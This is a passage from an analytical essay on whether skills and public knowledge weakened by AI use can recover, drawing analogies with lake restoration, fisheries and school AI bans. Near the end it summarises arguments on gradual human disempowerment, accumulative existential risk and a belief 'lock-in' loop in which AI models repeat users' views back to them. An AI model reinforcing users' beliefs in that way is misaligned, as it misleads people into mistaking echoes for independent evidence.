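These policies are a weak test so far of reducing the pressure on students' skills, because it is unclear how much they reduce AI use. Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, reports that New York was dropping 38 programs or disabling their AI features, and that the schools chancellor acknowledged others might remain. The city relies on parents to stop children from using AI for schoolwork at home. In the 30-month Chinese study, exam scores fell as AI sped up homework, so home use may matter more than use in class.

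The previous rule in Los Angeles allowed students to use AI only if they were at least 13 and supervised (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*), so the ban may change little for younger children.

Even a clear improvement in test scores would be hard to interpret. *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use* (Langreo and Prothero, 2026) reports that Los Angeles also had to introduce screen-time limits this year, and New York introduced its own together with its AI policy. Either the screen-time limits or the AI restrictions could raise scores. Comparing New York's eighth and ninth graders would not separate the two effects, because most high-school classes restrict AI as well.

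One year may also be too short, since the full effect in the Chinese study took about two years to appear. Both cities banned ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and reversed the bans within months. The bans came so soon after ChatGPT's release that students had little lost skill to recover.

The districts could still learn a lot if they measured students' actual AI use at school and at home, and tested those students without AI before, during and after the ban. Districts with similar screen-time limits but no AI ban could serve as a comparison. The tests should include unfamiliar problems, because routine exercises can hide a loss of skill.

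New York's high-school AI pilots could be used for a randomised experiment. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* promises a "limited evaluation plan" and says officials will review applications case by case. If more classes apply than the city can accept, choosing among them by lottery would make the classes with and without AI comparable. About 290 classes of 25 in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, assuming that 15 per cent of the variation in scores is between classes. The pilots have room for about 2,000 classes of that size. But most of the approved tools allow less than an hour of use a week, so the result would not apply to unrestricted chatbots.

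To find out whether a ban is enough, researchers would have to compare students with different histories of AI use. Battu suggests bringing groups to the same level of AI use by different routes, then randomly giving some of them extra training. In a school, these could be students who all use little AI now but used different amounts before. If the former heavy users caught up without extra training, their recovery would only have been delayed. If they caught up only with the training, the ban alone would not have been enough.

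### Clearing up old damage

At Barton Broad, managers dredged the lake bed to remove phosphorus that remained after the wastewater flowing in had become cleaner. The scientific publisher Wiley faced a similar task after it bought Hindawi, a publisher of open-access journals, in 2021. Businesses that sell fake research had placed thousands of papers in Hindawi's journals. Wiley retracted more than 11,300 papers, closed 19 journals and expected to lose $35 million to $40 million in revenue in one financial year. AI did not cause most of this, but it makes fake papers cheaper to produce.

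Retraction reduces the spread of false claims without ending it. Furman, Jensen and Murray (2012), in *Governing knowledge in the scientific community*, found that retracting a biomedical paper lowered its later citations by about 65 per cent. Suppose copying adds 10 per cent a year to the number of false claims in circulation and correction removes 8 per cent, so the total grows even if no new false claims arrive. If retraction cut copying by 65 per cent, the total would halve in about 15 years. Retraction would work only for claims that somebody had identified as false.

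### Weakening the loop

In murky shallow lakes, managers remove fish to stop them from stirring up the mud. For news, payments from AI companies could weaken the loop in which publishers lose visits, cut reporting and then lose more visits. In the example by Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, no healthy state exists when AI and other intermediaries take 60 per cent of reading time, but one reappears if they pay publishers about 17 per cent of what the lost reading would have earned. If they take 80 per cent, the required payment rises to about 37 per cent.

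Laws that require such payments have had mixed results. After Australia introduced one in 2021, Google and Facebook reportedly paid publishers about A$200 million a year. But in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its agreements. In Canada, Meta blocked news in 2023 to avoid paying. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets there lost 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram within a year.

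Payments also have to reach the people who produce new knowledge. A newspaper can use the money to hire reporters, but when Stack Overflow sells its old answers, the volunteers who wrote them get no new reason to contribute. The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies faster access to Wikipedia's content, which is otherwise free. These sales brought in about $3.4 million in 2023–24, less than 2 per cent of the foundation's revenue.

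Sharing human knowledge more widely also weakens the loop. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, in their model, wider sharing always improves long-run welfare, whereas more accurate AI advice eventually reduces it.

The company Celera restricted the use of some human gene sequences until a public project had also sequenced them, which took up to two years. Williams (2013) found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* that this reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 per cent. The genes remained less studied after the restrictions ended, so removing the restrictions did not quickly undo their effects.

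Designers can weaken the loop for skills by changing how AI helps, as they did with the protective tutor in the Turkish trial. In Battu's terms, a better design reduces how much exploration AI replaces, so people can keep using AI and lose less capacity.

### Rebuilding from what survives

Lake managers sometimes fence off new plants until they take root. The equivalent for a skill is protected practice, in which people regularly work without AI. Battu's model shows why this can succeed after a ban has failed. In the benchmark, if a community with an adaptive capacity of 0.03 gives up AI, its capacity keeps declining because the minimum viable level is 0.046. If the community also raises exploration from 0.85 to 0.95, the minimum falls to 0.013 and capacity starts to grow. The extra practice can stop once capacity passes 0.046, after about five time units.

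The US Naval Academy brought back a skill in this way. It dropped its course on navigating by the stars in 1998, when satellite navigation had made the skill seem unnecessary, and reinstated it in 2015 because it worried that enemies could disrupt the satellites. It did not have to give up satellite navigation to do so. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the skill, because its graduates needed it to pass a licensing exam. A requirement that looks outdated can therefore preserve a skill that others later want back.

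Protected practice means worse results whenever AI does the work better. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres more often with AI than after they stopped using it. If AI caused the whole difference, doing every tenth colonoscopy without AI would mean that about 3 fewer of their examinations in every 1,000 found such a polyp. Experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI, so practising without it would probably do their patients little harm.

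### When recovery is possible but not worth its cost

A society might be able to restore a skill and still have good reason not to. To (2026), in *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis*, analyses this choice for resources such as fish. The stock x changes according to

dx/dt = f(x) − h

Here f(x) is natural growth and h is the harvest. If the stock falls below a tipping point, it grows more slowly at every stock level. With hysteresis, the stock must rise above a second, higher tipping point before fast growth returns. A planner can always reach that point by harvesting very little for long enough, so the damage is never strictly irreversible.

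To shows that the best plan may nevertheless be to leave the stock depleted. Recovery requires years of small harvests, and the reward comes only at the end. If the stock is close to the tipping point, recovery is quick enough to be worthwhile. Below a certain level, recovery takes too long, and the planner does better to accept slow growth for ever. Hysteresis raises that level. If slow growth is much worse than fast growth, even a tiny fall below the first tipping point can become permanent, because the planner can harvest so little during the recovery.

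A simpler calculation gives a sense of the times involved. Suppose people give up benefits worth C a year for T years and then gain B a year for ever. If they discount the future at a rate ρ, recovery is worthwhile only if

T < ln(1 + B/C) / ρ

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, with a yearly gain equal to the yearly sacrifice, recovery is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 23 years. If the gain is half the sacrifice, the limit is about 14 years. As the discount rate approaches zero, any finite recovery becomes worthwhile. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues, who count only the long-run average, can recommend a suspension of any length.

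The cod fishery off Atlantic Canada collapsed in the early 1990s and has not returned to sustainable levels after more than three decades of restricted fishing. The paper *To* uses it as an example of slow recovery and suggests that the same analysis could apply to human skills. However, the paper's model assumes a single planner who controls every harvest and knows the tipping points. Staying above the tipping point would be harder with many independent users.

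### How societies differ from lakes

Some differences make recovery easier for a society than for a lake. People can copy information without using up the original, so an accurate old version can survive in an archive, as much of the web from before ChatGPT has. This helps less with skills, because people who have a copy of a manual may still be unable to follow it.

People can also foresee harm and act before it happens, but it helps to know the threshold that triggers it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked groups to contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Groups that knew the exact threshold usually avoided the loss. Groups that knew only a range almost always failed, because each member had more reason to let others pay. If public knowledge and skills have such thresholds, nobody knows where they are.

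AI itself may help with repairs, unlike phosphorus, which never helps to clean a lake. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. But the same persuasive ability could strengthen false beliefs if someone instructed the chatbot to argue for them.

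Other differences make recovery harder. AI use immediately benefits the people whose skills it may weaken. Those who have lost the most skill would lose the most by giving up AI, so recovery requires a greater sacrifice as the damage grows. Farmers also profit from the fertiliser that pollutes a lake, but they do not need more of it as the lake deteriorates.

Individual users also have little reason to protect a capacity that mostly benefits others. Battu proved that, under certain conditions, users adopt more AI than is best for society. In an example with illustrative numbers, the best AI intensity for society is about 0.47, below the collapse threshold of 0.58, but users left to themselves choose the maximum.

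The officials, voters and experts who would have to repair a society's knowledge depend on that knowledge themselves, whereas a lake manager's judgement does not get worse as the water turns green. In Battu's equations, a small, constant amount of outside help removes the trap once AI use ends. If the help comes from the community itself and shrinks in proportion to the community's capacity, removing the trap requires an amount of help that, when the community is healthy, about equals all the rebuilding it already does.

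Societies contain many partly separate groups, so a profession that has relied less on AI, or a country that adopted it later, could supply teachers to the rest. This would be harder if everyone adopted the same tools at the same time.

### Whether the loss could be permanent

Some researchers argue that slow damage from AI could end in a loss from which humanity never recovers. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one. In the second, harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption together weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock it would once have survived. The hurricane at Lake Apopka was a similar shock, which came after years of gradual change.

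*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why people might be unable to stop such a process. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI does most of the work, institutions can neglect people and still prosper. Competition rewards the institutions that hand over the most to AI. People's loss of influence in one area also spreads to others, for example when firms that no longer need workers use their wealth to shape laws.

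Beliefs might become fixed too. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which AI models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and then learn from the strengthened beliefs. They found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of what people discussed with ChatGPT after OpenAI released new versions. The drops fit the hypothesis, but they could also have happened because people used the new versions for different tasks.

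These arguments describe different ways the damage could become permanent. Kulveit and colleagues mainly give reasons why nobody would reduce the pressure, which could make the damage last forever even if every skill and institution would recover once the pressure fell. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires damage that remains after the pressure falls. So far, it rests on a description of how harms might combine, without estimates of how strongly they reinforce one another or how fast societies repair them.

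Locked-in beliefs could show either a long lag or hysteresis. Suppose people have seen ten pieces of evidence for a false belief, and each time an AI repeats their view, they mistake it for independent evidence as strong as all they already had. Their apparent evidence doubles each round, so after five rounds they are as sure as if they had seen 320 pieces. If ten pieces of contrary evidence arrive each round, they cannot catch up while the doubling continues. Once it stops, the contrary evidence takes 32 rounds to match the apparent evidence for the belief, which is a long lag but not hysteresis. The belief could become self-sustaining if people grew so sure of it that they stopped looking at new evidence.

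Oil-rich states can rely less on taxes, so they offer a partial test of whether governments neglect people they do not need. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over a longer period and found no such harm. Oil-rich governments still need people for much other work, so neither result shows what would happen if AI did most of that work.

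Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) are more hopeful in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. That would leave time to respond. They recommend reforming institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Resilience is a good answer to Kasirzadeh's scenario, because a society further from its threshold can absorb a larger shock. It would also help where nobody can locate the threshold, just as a safety margin helps a lake manager. But slow change helps only if people notice the damage, and lakes can look healthy while phosphorus builds up in their sediment. Resilience also depends on some of the stocks at risk, such as skilled people and reliable information, so it is easier to build before they run down.

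Writing in mainland Greece is an example of a lost skill that returned with outside help. People there stopped writing for about four centuries after the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BC. They began again by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who had kept their own writing. Clay tablets in the old Greek script survived, but nobody could read them until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952.
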